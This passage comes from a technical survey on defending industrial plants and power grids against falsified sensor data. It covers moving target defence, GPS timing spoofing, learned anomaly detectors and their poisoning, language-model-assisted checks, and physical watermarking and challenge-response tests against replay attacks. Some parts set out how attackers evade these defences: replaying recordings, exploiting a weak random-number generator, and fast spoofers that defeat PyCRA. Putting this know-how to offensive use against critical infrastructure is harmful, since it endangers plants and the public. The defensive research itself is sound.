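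Comparing meter readings with a forecast limits how far they can be falsified without detection, but it misses moderate changes. It can also cause false alarms when demand really is unusual, such as when a factory shuts down. If the forecasting program learns from the same falsified readings, its predictions will gradually move towards the false values.

### Changing the network

An operator can also change the grid so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. Some transmission lines have devices that adjust their reactance, which affects how power divides between lines. After an adjustment, false readings that fit the old settings may not fit the new ones. Researchers call this a moving target defence. It resembles the test signals that some plants add to an industrial process.

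Xiao and Weng tested moving target defense on a simulated 118-bus grid with adjustable devices on about a fifth of the lines (*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, October 2026). Their program proposes several different sets of adjustments for the same conditions. With these adjustments, the standard residual test caught 98.5 percent of attacks based on the old grid model, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It caught 95.7 percent with an earlier method that calculates a single best set.

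The adjustments push power onto less economical routes. They raised generation costs by an average of $1,700 an hour, while the earlier method added $5,300 an hour. The new adjustments would add almost $15 million a year if the operator used them continuously. About 6 percent of the new program's proposals failed a basic power-flow calculation, so the operator has to check each one before using it.

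These detection rates apply to an attacker who has not noticed the change. An attacker who keeps watching the readings could learn the new configuration, especially if the operator reuses the same few settings. Xiao and Weng cite an earlier analysis suggesting that hourly changes may be frequent enough. Chen and colleagues treat the cost of the devices as negligible because they assume the grid already has them, but a grid without them would have to buy and install them.

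### Spoofed satellite time

A PMU calculates the phase angle by comparing the voltage with a reference wave that it generates from its own clock. It usually sets this clock by satellite signals such as GPS. A spoofed signal can shift the clock and so falsify the angle, even though nobody has touched the grid or the data link. The error is:

angle error in degrees = 360 × frequency × clock error in seconds

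At 60 hertz, a one-microsecond clock error shifts the measured phase angle by 0.0216 degrees, which is harmless for most purposes, but a one-millisecond error shifts it by 21.6 degrees. The power flow between two buses depends on the sine of the difference between their angles. If the true difference is 5 degrees, a clock error of 46 microseconds adds another degree, and the calculated flow rises by about 20 percent. A flow meter on the line would not show this rise, so state estimation can expose a large clock error.

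The danger is greater when a controller acts directly on the angle. *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks* (Provan and Zhu, 2026) studies a generator that has separated from the main grid and must stay in step with it until they reconnect. The controller compares two PMUs, one on each side of an open circuit breaker. At 50 hertz, a 0.56-millisecond difference between their clocks would make the controller hold the generator 10 degrees out of step while reporting a perfect match. Closing the breaker could then cause a damaging surge.

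#### Comparing satellites and clocks

A receiver's own accuracy estimate is a poor indicator of spoofing. Baweja's *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026) analysed a recording from a live spoofing test in Norway in 2024. The spoofed signal shifted the receiver's time by about 1.01 milliseconds, which would shift a 60-hertz phase angle by almost 22 degrees. Throughout the test, the receiver reported that its time was accurate to 51 nanoseconds or better.

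A receiver can check satellite time against a local oscillator, a circuit that keeps time without satellites. This works well against a sudden jump. But the receiver normally keeps correcting its oscillator to match satellite time, so a slow false drift shifts the oscillator too. In the recording, a cumulative sum test on the local clock raised an alarm only after the error had reached about 993 microseconds.

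Comparing the satellites with each other worked much better. The receiver can calculate the time separately from each satellite's signal, and these results normally differ by about 22 nanoseconds. During the attack, the spread passed the alarm limit of 110 nanoseconds about four minutes before the time error reached its full size. Baweja estimates that the time error at that point was between 0.3 and 3.7 microseconds, or at most 0.08 degrees of phase at 60 hertz. However, the check relies on small inconsistencies in the false signals, which a more precise spoofer might avoid. The result also comes from a single spoofing recording and a receiver designed for positioning rather than timekeeping.

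After an alarm, the receiver can stop following the satellites and run on its own oscillator. For this receiver, Baweja calculates an error allowance of about 0.46 microseconds for the first minute, or 1.8 microseconds with a wider safety margin. The error keeps growing, so the receiver needs another source of time during a long attack. *Quantum Protocols for Time Synchronisation and Distribution* (2026) describes eLoran, a radio system with transmitters on the ground, and network time over optical fibre as realistic backups.

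#### Auditing the clocks

An operator can also periodically check each PMU's clock against an independent time source. Provan and Zhu calculated how long the operator can wait between checks. In their model, an attacker can shift each clock by at most 20 microseconds a second. An attacker who shifts two clocks in opposite directions could reach the dangerous difference of 0.56 milliseconds between them in about 14 seconds. A slower attack is harder to notice because the drift can look like a small change in grid frequency or load.

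They found that the time between audits could be up to 8.4 times as long if the operator combined all the evidence, including the phase readings, local oscillators and any trusted phase reference, instead of testing each monitor separately. But this figure assumes only a 50 percent chance of catching an attack, with a false-alarm probability of 0.1 percent and a test designed for that particular attack. A real operator would not know the attack in advance and would probably need more frequent audits.

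## Detectors that learn normal behaviour from data

A learned detector fits one general-purpose model to recordings of normal operation, usually for many sensors at once, whereas physics-based checks need an equation or rule for each relation they test. The detector needs no examples of attacks, which suits a plant that has never recorded one. However, it treats everything in its training data as normal, including errors, and it can flag a new but harmless condition as tampering.

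### From normal records to an anomaly score

Training usually starts with data from the historian. The software puts all sensors on a common scale, for example by converting each sensor's lowest normal reading to 0 and its highest to 1. It then cuts the recording into windows, each containing a few consecutive readings from every sensor. A model learns to reproduce or predict these readings, and the size of its error becomes the anomaly score. Engineers use a separate part of the normal recording to choose a threshold. In operation, the software scores each new window and raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold.

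#### Principal component analysis

Suppose two gauges on the same pipe normally read between 4 and 6 bar and agree with each other. On a chart with one gauge on each axis, the normal readings lie along a diagonal line. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds this line, which is the direction in which the readings vary most. With many sensors, it keeps several such directions and discards the rest. The software then rebuilds each new set of readings from the directions it kept:

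x̂ = μ + V Vᵀ(x − μ)

score = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the list of readings, μ is the list of their normal averages, and the columns of V are the directions. If both gauges read 5.5 bar, the point lies on the line and the score is zero. If they read 5.5 and 4.5, the nearest point on the line is 5 and 5, so the score is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. This combination is abnormal even though each reading is normal on its own. Two readings of 20 bar would also score zero, so the plant still needs a range check.

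#### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. PCA also compresses and rebuilds data, but it captures only linear relations. An autoencoder can also learn curved ones, such as how pressure loss in a pipe grows faster than the flow.

The autoencoder that Nijsse and colleagues used takes a window of ten consecutive readings from every sensor, five seconds apart, compresses it into 24 numbers, and rebuilds the readings from those numbers. Training minimises the average squared error between the original and rebuilt readings. Because the network is trained only on normal windows, its errors are usually larger on abnormal ones, but some attacks produce windows that it can rebuild well.

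#### Forecasting networks

A forecasting network predicts the next readings from recent ones. It may be a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the readings, or a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, divided each sensor's residual by the largest one in its normal data:

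R = |y − ŷ| ÷ largest normal residual

Their detector raises an alarm when the highest R among all sensors stays above a threshold for a set time. Because each sensor has its own R, the operator can see which sensors' readings deviate from the forecast.

A detector that forecasts sensor readings can miss tampering if its forecasts follow the false readings. When Kravchik and Shabtai modelled each sensor separately, their network often relied on the sensor's latest values and detected only abrupt changes. Predicting further ahead exposed more attacks but caused more false alarms. Modelling related sensors together made detection more complete and helped locate attacks more accurately.

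#### Graph models

A graph model represents each sensor as a point and learns which points to connect. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, describe one that works in four steps:

1. It summarises the last minute of each sensor's readings as a list of 128 numbers.
2. It compares these lists and selects up to six related sensors for each one.
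3. It combines the summaries of the related sensors to reconstruct each sensor's readings.
4. It averages the reconstruction errors over all sensors to get the anomaly score.

The connections the model draws between pieces of equipment can help an operator trace an alarm. In one SWaT attack on a pressure sensor in the filtration stage, the largest error appeared at a flow meter in the filter-cleaning stage, and the model had connected the two stages. Koistinen and colleagues judged that 15 of 20 alarms pointed to the right equipment and 12 showed at least part of the right cause. Without information about the plant's layout, the model also connected pumps that merely ran at similar times.

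### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is a percentile of the scores from normal data. Nijsse and colleagues used the 99.5th percentile, which leaves 0.5 percent of normal windows above the threshold, or about 86 a day at one window every five seconds. Kravchik and Shabtai set a limit on false alarms in normal data, then looked for the lowest combination of threshold and waiting time that met it.

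Researchers also often choose the threshold that gives the best result on recorded attacks. A plant without such recordings cannot do this.

Conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee on the false-alarm rate. Suppose the software has scored 9,999 normal windows that it did not use for training, and the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The threshold is the tenth-highest of these scores. If a new window also comes from normal operation, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 10,000, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is ten in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of scores, but only if new normal windows behave like the calibration windows.

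Koistinen and colleagues applied this idea to increases in the score from one window to the next. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and a window every ten seconds, they expected about one false alarm every three hours. On SWaT, the detector found 20 of 41 attacks, compared with 15 when they chose the threshold for the best score. The alarm marks a sudden rise, so it may stop while the attack continues. A falsification that grows slowly may never raise the score fast enough to trigger the alarm, but a cumulative sum test might catch it.

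Eight false alarms a day are still too many for most control rooms. Koistinen and colleagues cite a view that even one every six months can be excessive. Meeting that standard would require a false-alarm rate of about one per million windows. Calibrating a threshold for that rate would take at least a million normal windows, or almost four months of clean data at ten-second intervals, and the plant would have to behave the same way throughout.

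### What drift does to a detector

Koistinen and colleagues trained their model on SWaT data from 2015 and applied it to normal data from 2017. The false-alarm rate rose about tenfold, to three or four alarms an hour. Many of these alarms came from the same few sensors, including a chemical analyser.

Recalibrating the threshold with the 2017 data brought the false-alarm rate back down, and the rate stayed low on data from 2019. But the model no longer detected the 2019 attacks effectively, and a new model trained on the 2017 data had the same problem. The 2019 recordings contain only 11 attacks on the physical process, so the evidence is rough, but it shows that a detector can have a low false-alarm rate and still be poor at detecting attacks.

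Recalibrating the threshold helps most when the readings shift but their relations stay the same. If an ageing probe reads slightly too high, normal scores may rise a little, and a higher threshold will prevent false alarms. If engineers change how the pumps operate, the learned relations may be wrong. A threshold high enough to stop the false alarms may then cause the detector to miss attacks as well, so engineers need to retrain the model.

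Sensor readings can begin to drift within days, as they did in SWaT's chemical analysers. Kravchik and Shabtai used a statistical test to exclude sensors whose readings had shifted between the normal recording and the attacks. Their detector also did better when it rescaled its residuals with statistics from the test period. In a working plant, updating the detector this way could make it treat a false reading as normal, just as updating a camera's reference image can make a covered lens look normal. Someone should therefore inspect an instrument that keeps causing alarms before recalibrating the detector.

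### Simple methods and neural networks

Most comparisons of learned detectors use the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged records that belong to an attack, and recall is the share of attack records that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Kravchik and Shabtai tested neural networks and PCA on SWaT and on BATADAL, a simulated town water network with recorded attacks. The results were close, although the researchers had expected the neural networks to beat PCA clearly.

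| Method | F1 on SWaT | F1 on BATADAL |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on single records | 0.817 | 0.875 |
| PCA on windows of seven records | 0.879 | 0.600 |
| Autoencoder | 0.844 | 0.919 |
| Convolutional forecasting network | 0.871 | 0.833 |

They attributed PCA's success on SWaT to the many linear relations between its sensors. PCA also trains much faster because it calculates the solution directly. However, a window length of seven, the best of ten on SWaT, did badly on BATADAL. A plant that chose its settings from someone else's results could get a much worse detector.

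Simple methods can also fail. Koistinen and colleagues tried a clustering method and a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the normal records. Both flagged more than 80 percent of normal SWaT windows. However, an SVM reached an F1 of 0.814 on SWaT in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026). Part of the difference may come from how the two studies divided the data. Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random for most detectors, so a training record could come from a second before or after a test record. Koistinen and colleagues kept the records in order, so drift could affect their result.

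A detector can also get a high F1 score by finding one long attack, even if it misses many short ones. One network in Koistinen and colleagues' comparison scored 0.72 although it found only two attacks.

These results suggest that a plant should try PCA first and adopt a neural network only if it outperforms PCA on the plant's own later data. Neither method stops a capable attacker. Ozbek and colleagues review studies in which informed attackers hid their changes from learned detectors by altering several sensors together.

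### A detector inside simulated oil-terminal controllers

A detector that runs inside the PLCs can check readings before they reach the supervisory system. Das, Werth and Morris (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network-LSTM Based Physical Sensor Anomaly Detector*, built one for a simulated oil terminal with 12 controllers. They used OpenPLC, an open-source controller whose program they could modify.

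The controllers share their readings with each other. Each has forecasting networks that predict the next change in a sensor's value from that sensor's last three changes and the states of pumps and valves. Where sensors on two controllers are strongly correlated, one controller can also predict the other's readings. This helps if an intruder has taken over the controller next to the sensor with false readings.

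Das and colleagues trained the networks on 37 hours of normal operation, then simulated three attacks. The first delayed a tanker truck's level reading by seven seconds, which could cause an overflow. The second falsified five pipeline pressure readings on one controller while a valve was closed. A controller at the tank farm detected one of the false pressures using its own pressure and flow readings. The third falsified pressure readings on three controllers during ship loading. The system detected all three attacks, although some networks briefly missed the delayed level reading when it matched the true level.

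The system took an average of 34 milliseconds to log a false reading. The controller's cycle time stayed at 50 milliseconds over a 24-hour test, so the detector did not slow down control.

Das and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so the detector's practical value is unclear. The detector accepts a reading within a band based on the standard deviation of its last 20 predictions. During steady operation, the predictions may hardly vary, and the band could become narrower than the sensor's ordinary noise. The simulation may also lack the worn valves and ageing sensors of a real terminal.

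### Attack records in the training data

A detector can learn to ignore an attack if records of it end up in the training data labelled as normal. This can happen when an engineer exports the wrong hours from the historian or when nobody noticed the attack at the time. An intruder could also alter the stored records.

Ozbek and colleagues tested 11 detectors on SWaT with contaminated training data. In some trials they added attack records, numbering 1 to 10 percent of the normal records and chosen either at random or for their similarity to normal operation. In other trials they added noise to normal records. The table shows six of the detectors.

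| Detector | Basis of the score | F1 with clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error in rebuilding from the main directions | 0.813 | 0.045 |
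| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The LSTM autoencoder had the highest F1 with clean training data, but adding 1 percent of random attack records cut it from 0.881 to 0.440. The nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.848 to 0.335. If its training data contain five records from an attack, another record from the same attack will have five close neighbours and look normal. PCA is less sensitive because a few records barely change the main directions of variation in the whole dataset. The added noise had little effect on any detector.

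The random split probably made the nearest-neighbour result worse than it would be for a new attack, since the training data could include a contaminated record from one second before a test record. In other respects the test was easier on the detectors. Ozbek and colleagues set the thresholds with clean, labelled data, which a plant with contaminated records may not have. They also did not design the added records to do as much damage as possible, and they cite earlier work in which deliberate contamination distorted PCA.

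### Checking data before shared training

One plant's records cover a limited range of conditions, so several plants may want to train a detector together. In federated learning, each plant trains a copy of the detector on its own data and sends only the changes in the model to a server, which combines them. This keeps each plant's readings private, but it also prevents whoever runs the server from checking the training data. A compromised plant could include recordings of an attack in its normal data, which would train the shared detector to ignore that attack at every plant.

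Nijsse and colleagues developed their process invariants for this problem. Before a plant can contribute, an admission test checks its training data and rejects any batch in which more than 1 percent of rows break an invariant. To evaluate the test, the team divided SWaT's normal recording among ten imaginary plants and made three of them malicious. The malicious plants added recorded attacks to their training data, a method the team calls replay poisoning.

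When the server simply averaged the plants' contributions, the poisoning lowered recall on the targeted attacks by 11.7 percentage points. The overall F1 score did not fall, so an operator who checked only that score would have missed the drop in recall.

With nine invariants, the admission test recovered 78 percent of the recall lost to replay poisoning (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 97 percent), combined across five methods of merging the plants' contributions. The attackers knew the invariants and adjusted their data to satisfy them. These adjustments distorted the recorded attacks and by themselves recovered 55 percent of the lost recall. The test admitted 38 of the 60 adjusted batches, and rejecting the other 22 raised the recovery to 78 percent. The test rejected none of the honest plants' data.

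With only five invariants, rejecting batches added no significant benefit beyond the effect of the attackers' own adjustments. A plant with few meters would have few usable invariants, so it would probably be less protected. All ten imaginary plants in the experiment also had the same equipment, while real waterworks would each need their own invariants.

A more basic problem is that the method does not tie a plant's contribution to the data that was checked. A malicious plant can submit honest data for the test and train on something else. Nijsse and colleagues built a way to prove cryptographically that a batch satisfies the invariants without revealing its readings, but a plant could still train on different data.

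### Language models as detectors

Language models could in principle examine plant readings without special training. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) tried this on SWaT in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*. Monitoring the whole plant required more than their computer's 96 gigabytes of graphics memory, so they gave the model one part of the process at a time.

The model then raised alerts almost constantly, making the attacks impossible to recognise, except in a part of the plant where readings varied little. Lenz and colleagues also could not trace the reasoning behind an alert, so an operator would have had no good way to separate true alarms from false ones. They tested only one approach, and other models or ways of presenting the data could give better results.

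A language model can have a smaller role, as in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026). Fixed rules examine each 30-second window first, and the software queries a language model only if no rule gives an answer. The software rejects the model's answers if they have the wrong format or contradict the state of the pumps and valves. The system detected all four attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in the stretch of normal operation tested. However, the main test covered only about 1,400 records, and the four rules target the same four kinds of attack. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much the language model contributed.

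### Language models as authors of checks

A language model can also write checks that engineers review and ordinary software then runs. The plant pays for the model's work once, and the checks always give the same result for the same data.

#### Checks drafted from plant documents

*InvarLLM* starts with a plant's manuals, tables and diagrams. A language model lists the equipment, groups related signals and drafts invariants as equations without numbers, such as "the change in tank level depends on inflow and outflow". Other software then measures how strongly the two sides of each equation depend on each other in recorded data and discards equations where the dependence is weak. Five language models together drafted 80 different invariants for SWaT, of which the data supported 38, and 74 for the water distribution testbed, of which the data supported 12.

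To detect attacks, the software repeatedly fits the numbers in each equation to a sliding window of 10 to 65 minutes of data. If a sensor starts giving false readings partway through the window, no single set of numbers fits the data from both before and after the change, and the error rises sharply. Slow drift causes fewer alarms because the fitted numbers can change along with the readings. Once the whole window lies inside an attack, the equation may fit again and the alarm stops. During a ten-hour attack on SWaT, for example, the software raised alarms only at the start and end.

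The software detected 29 of 36 attacks on SWaT and 13 of 15 on the distribution testbed. It raised no false alarms if every alarm that overlaps an attack counts as correct. But only about 42 percent of the flagged SWaT records belonged to an attack. The rest covered about four and a half hours over four days, mostly just after attacks, when the window still contained false readings. An operator might accept these long alarms but could have trouble telling when the readings were safe to use again.

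#### Checks that an agent tests as it writes

*PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) lets a language model test its proposed checks as it develops them. The model is given a description of the plant and tools for examining normal data, but no recorded attacks. It proposes a relation, such as a pump's flow depending on whether the pump is running and how much it raises the pressure. The software fits the relation's parameters to part of the data and reports how often the check would raise false alarms on another part. It also shifts readings to test whether the check would detect the change. The model revises its proposals and finally submits between 4 and 24 checks.

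The detector calculates a residual for each check and scales it so that 1 marks the edge of normal behaviour. It raises an alarm when the highest value passes a threshold and identifies the equipment involved. Designing the detector with Claude Opus 5.5 took a little over three minutes. Scoring three months of hourly data took 33 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

On BATADAL's seven test attacks, PIA reached an F1 of 0.878. PCA scored 0.504, the best result among six conventional detectors and ahead of four neural ones. The main difference was recall, which was 87 percent for PIA and 35 percent for PCA. The conventional detectors often detected the start of an attack but stopped flagging it when replayed or shifted readings began to hide the effects. In one case, PIA's alarm continued because the replayed pressure at one pumping station was inconsistent with the live pressure at its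 neighbour.

Testing against data mattered more than the plant description. Without the testing tools, F1 fell by 0.28. When the model had the tools but only anonymous signal names and a one-sentence description, F1 was still 0.858. This makes it less likely that the model succeeded by remembering published accounts of BATADAL. However, the alarms identified the right equipment less often in this test.

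PIA's lead over conventional detectors may be smaller than these figures suggest. Kravchik and Shabtai had reported F1 scores of 0.875 for PCA and 0.919 for an autoencoder on BATADAL. But they tried many network settings and presented the best, while Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues applied one threshold rule, based on normal data, to every method. PIA's clearer advantage is that an engineer can read its checks and replace one when the plant changes, without retraining the rest.

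PIA and all the other detectors largely missed one attack. The attacker changed a tank's level reading on its way to a controller, while the level reported to the supervisory system stayed in its normal range. PIA raised an alarm for only 19 percent of the attack, around a single brief disturbance.

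## Detecting replayed readings with deliberate test signals

Replayed readings come from normal operation, so a detector that looks only for abnormal data can miss them. An operator can expose them with a test signal, a small and unpredictable change to the process. Replayed readings will not show the response that live readings would. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares replay attacks to intruders who play back old security video. A guard who suspects this can walk past the camera and check whether he appears on the screen.

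### Why passive checks miss a replay

If an attacker replays only the example tank's level, it will not match the live flow readings. If the attacker also replays both flows, the readings satisfy the mass balance, because they did so when the attacker recorded them.

*A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) describes such a case at WADI, a water distribution testbed next to SWaT. A simulated thief diverted water while replaying old pressure, flow and valve readings. The residuals stayed within CUSUM's limits, so no alarm sounded.

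Comparing the readings with the controller's commands may not help either. The controller also receives the recording, so it soon issues the same commands as it did during the recording, and the old readings fit them. The readings may not match at first, for example if the recording starts 5 centimetres above the present level. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli, 2021) shows that detection depends on whether this mismatch shrinks or grows. If 40 percent of it remains after each reading, 5 centimetres shrink to half a millimetre within five readings, and the residual test can no longer detect the replay. If the mismatch grows, the test will eventually detect it.

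### Raising the inflow for ten minutes

The example tank normally gains 2 centimetres a minute. Suppose the operator raises its inflow from 60 to 63 cubic metres an hour for ten minutes. The extra half cubic metre, spread over a floor of 10 square metres, adds 5 centimetres to the level. The level should therefore rise by 25 centimetres, but readings replayed from normal filling would show a rise of only 20 centimetres.

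The CUSUM from the earlier example would not detect this gap, because the gap grows by 0.5 centimetres a minute and the test allows 0.6. The software should compare the total rise over the ten minutes with the prediction. The inlet meter's 2 percent error could account for about 2 of the missing 5 centimetres, so a threshold of 3.5 centimetres would separate a replay from a normal error. Afterwards the operator can lower the inflow to 57 for ten minutes to remove the extra water.

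The operator has to run the test at random times. If it ran every day at noon, a recording from the previous noon would show the right response.

### Physical watermarking

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a continuous version of this test in 2009, now known as physical watermarking. The controller calculates its usual command u\* and adds a random number Δu:

u = u\* + Δu

The random numbers average zero and have a known variance Q. The detector knows each one and includes it in its prediction. It then squares the residuals, divides them by their normal variance P, and adds up the results over a window of T readings from each of m sensors. In normal operation this sum, g, averages mT. During a replay it settles at a higher average:

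average g = mT + 2T × trace(Cᵀ P⁻¹ C V)

V = Σ Fⁱ B Q Bᵀ (Fⁱ)ᵀ, for i = 0, 1, 2, …

B and C are the matrices from the state-space model, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. F describes how much of a mismatch remains after each reading, so V measures how strongly past random commands still affect the prediction. The factor of 2 arises because the replayed readings both lack the effect of the current random commands and contain the effect of old ones.

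With a single level gauge, these are all ordinary numbers. Suppose a controller holds the tank's level steady, and the watermark varies the inflow with a standard deviation of 1.5 cubic metres an hour. This moves the level by about 0.25 centimetres a minute, so BQBᵀ is 0.0625. If F is 0.4, V is 0.0625 ÷ (1 − 0.16), or about 0.074. If normal residuals also have a standard deviation of 0.25 centimetres, each replayed reading adds about 2.4 to the average of g. Over ten readings, g averages 10 in normal operation and about 34 during a replay. The alarm limit for a 5 percent false-alarm rate is 18.3.

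The watermark makes control less accurate. Engineers can measure this with a cost J, the average of a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. The watermark raises it by:

increase in J = trace[(R + BᵀSB) Q]

R is the weight on the commands, and S measures the future loss of control performance from a deviation. Both the detection term and the performance loss are proportional to Q, so halving the variance halves both. In the tank, g would then average only 22 during a replay. A window of 40 readings would restore a clear gap, with an average of 88 against a limit of 56, but the operator would wait four times as long for a decision. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, looked for the watermark that gives the best detection for a given loss of control performance.

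Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, simulated four connected tanks with two pumps and two level sensors. Their watermark raised the control cost by 30 percent, and the detector had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each window of ten readings. That rate would be far too high for continuous use, so a plant would need a higher detection threshold, and then a stronger watermark or a longer window to compensate.

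Taking readings more often can make replayed readings harder to detect. In a simulation of a hovering drone by Yaghooti and colleagues, detection was best with a reading every 0.1 seconds. At much shorter intervals, measurement noise hid the effect of the watermark. However, the control cost was 38 percent higher at 0.1 seconds than at 0.01 seconds.

### Random valve movements at a water testbed

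Ahmed and colleagues tested watermarking on real equipment at WADI, where six tanks represent customers. Normally a controller adjusts each tank's inlet valve until the flow meets demand. The researchers overrode the controller and moved the valves at random between 25 and 45 percent open. Moving a valve outside roughly this range, or by a very small amount, hardly changed the flow, so the meter would not have shown the watermark. The valves also had to stay in each position long enough for the flow to settle.

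The detector used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare blocks of residuals from watermarked operation with blocks from a replay. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

| Readings per block | Replay detected, tanks 1 to 5 | Replay detected, tank 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67–88% | 53% |
| 60 | 72–91% | 57% |
| 120 | 89–100% | 60% |
| 250 | 100% | 71% |
| 500 | 100% | 81% |

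The sixth tank did much worse with the same valve range, so a plant would have to tune and test the watermark at each location. The results table also has no false-alarm rates, which makes the perfect scores hard to judge. The valve movements were large and met demand only on average, and each experiment had just two hours before the tanks were full.

Frequent movement also uses energy and wears out valves. Ahmed and colleagues expect little trouble with modern equipment and cite pneumatic valves that last more than 200 million cycles. At one cycle a minute, such a valve would last about 380 years, but an old motorised valve might wear out much sooner.

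A watermark also changes the normal data, so a detector trained on earlier recordings may flag the random movements as abnormal. Engineers would then have to retrain it with the watermark running.

### Attacks that a watermark misses

If someone adds 20 centimetres to the live level reading, it still rises and falls with the random inflow, so the watermark test passes. Weerakkody and colleagues point out that watermarking fails against false data whose error does not depend on the commands, so the plant still needs duplicate sensors and physics-based checks.

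Watermarking also fails if the attacker can read the commands and knows the process well enough to simulate its response. At least some pumps or valves must therefore receive secret commands, for example over an encrypted connection. Stuxnet ran on the controller itself and could have read a watermark added there, so a separate device would have had to add the watermark and check the response. The random numbers also need protection. Weerakkody and colleagues show that an insider could use past data to work out the settings of a weak random-number generator and then predict every later watermark.

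Ahmed and colleagues did not test recordings made while the watermark was running. Such a recording contains realistic random movements, so a detector has to check for the exact watermark signal being sent at that moment, not just for the right amount of variation.

A failed test does not prove that there is an attack, because a jammed float also ignores a change in inflow.

### Silencing a sensor that emits a signal

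Radar and ultrasonic gauges send out a pulse and time its echo. If the gauge stops transmitting, the echo should stop too, and any similar signal that still arrives must come from somewhere else. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) uses this in a detection method called PyCRA, in which the sensor stops transmitting at random moments for a few milliseconds at a time. The water in a tank hardly moves in that time, so the test disturbs the process far less than a watermark does.

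A careful attacker will stop transmitting as soon as the sensor does, but no transmitter can stop instantly, and PyCRA relies on this delay. The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, so the software predicts how it will fade and averages the squared residuals during the silence. In one example, the residual exceeded the threshold even though the false signal disappeared in 2 milliseconds and the sensor's own signal took about 35.

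Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on a magnetic sensor that measures the speed of a toothed wheel, using a second coil to produce the false signal. When the sensor took 10,000 samples a second, PyCRA could reliably detect an attacker who needed 500 to 700 microseconds to stop the false signal. At 30,000 samples a second, it could detect one who needed only 100 to 200 microseconds. They also surveyed commercial coils strong enough for such an attack and found that these take much longer than 200 microseconds to stop.

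The software could also identify which frequencies in the signal were false and keep reporting the true wheel speed, but only if the attacker was slower, with a delay of 10 to 15 milliseconds in most cases. Shoukry and colleagues expected the method to work for radar and ultrasound too, but did not test either.

#### The fast attacker

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) argued in *Sampling Race* that an attacker who stops transmitting fast enough can avoid detection. A digital receiver takes samples at intervals, 100 microseconds apart at 10,000 samples a second, so a false signal that stops between two samples may leave no trace. Shin and colleagues built PyCRA into a medical drop counter and bypassed it completely with cheap electronics. They concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing such sensors existed at the time.

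Defenders can sample faster, and Shoukry and colleagues note that good microcontrollers can take about 200,000 samples a second. This shortens the time an attacker has to react but doesn't eliminate it, and attackers can buy faster hardware too.

Shoukry and colleagues also proposed a "confusion phase", in which the sensor transmits weakly for a random time after the silence before returning to full strength. The attacker has to detect the weak signal through noise to know when to resume the false signal. Resuming too early reveals the false signal, and resuming late gives the sensor some true readings. Halving the sensor's signal strength makes the attacker's delay four times as long.

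Repeating the test makes the attacker's mistakes add up. If the attacker has a probability α of making a mistake in each test, the chance of detection after K tests is at least:

1 − (1 − α)ᴷ

With a 1 percent chance of a mistake in each test, 100 tests detect the attack with a probability of at least 63 percent. The confusion phase probably helps less at the start of a silence, when a full-strength signal disappears and the change is easy to notice. Shin and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason not to rely on PyCRA alone. PyCRA also cannot protect thermometers or other sensors that emit nothing, or detect a program that changes the reading after the sensor has sent it.

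### Variants that disturb the process less

Some newer methods change the timing of commands instead of their size. *Scanning the Cycle* (2021) describes adding a random delay to a PLC's program, which changes how long each of the PLC's cycles takes. The tests covered ten PLCs, six of them at SWaT, and four devices from a power-grid testbed. In *Time Constant* (2024), the random delay affects the control action itself, and the detector looks for its effect in SWaT's sensor readings. A delay can work with a pump that can only be on or off.

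In *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks*, Ferrari and Teixeira (2020) put the watermark in the sensor readings instead of disturbing the process. A filter at the sensor alters each reading, and a matching filter at the receiver restores it. The filters switch settings over time, so an old recording no longer matches the receiver's filter. This scheme doesn't reduce control quality, but like a digital signature, it cannot detect tampering that happens before the reading reaches the first filter.

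A watermark's strength can also vary over time. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices, to train a program that keeps the random signal weak in normal operation and strengthens it when readings look suspicious. They tested it on an emulated machine-tool controller, a simulated spring system and a real stepper motor. The program detected replays quickly and balanced energy use against control quality better than a watermark of fixed strength. However, engineers have to tune it for each process and set a safe upper limit on the signal.

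#### Checking a defensive change in simulation

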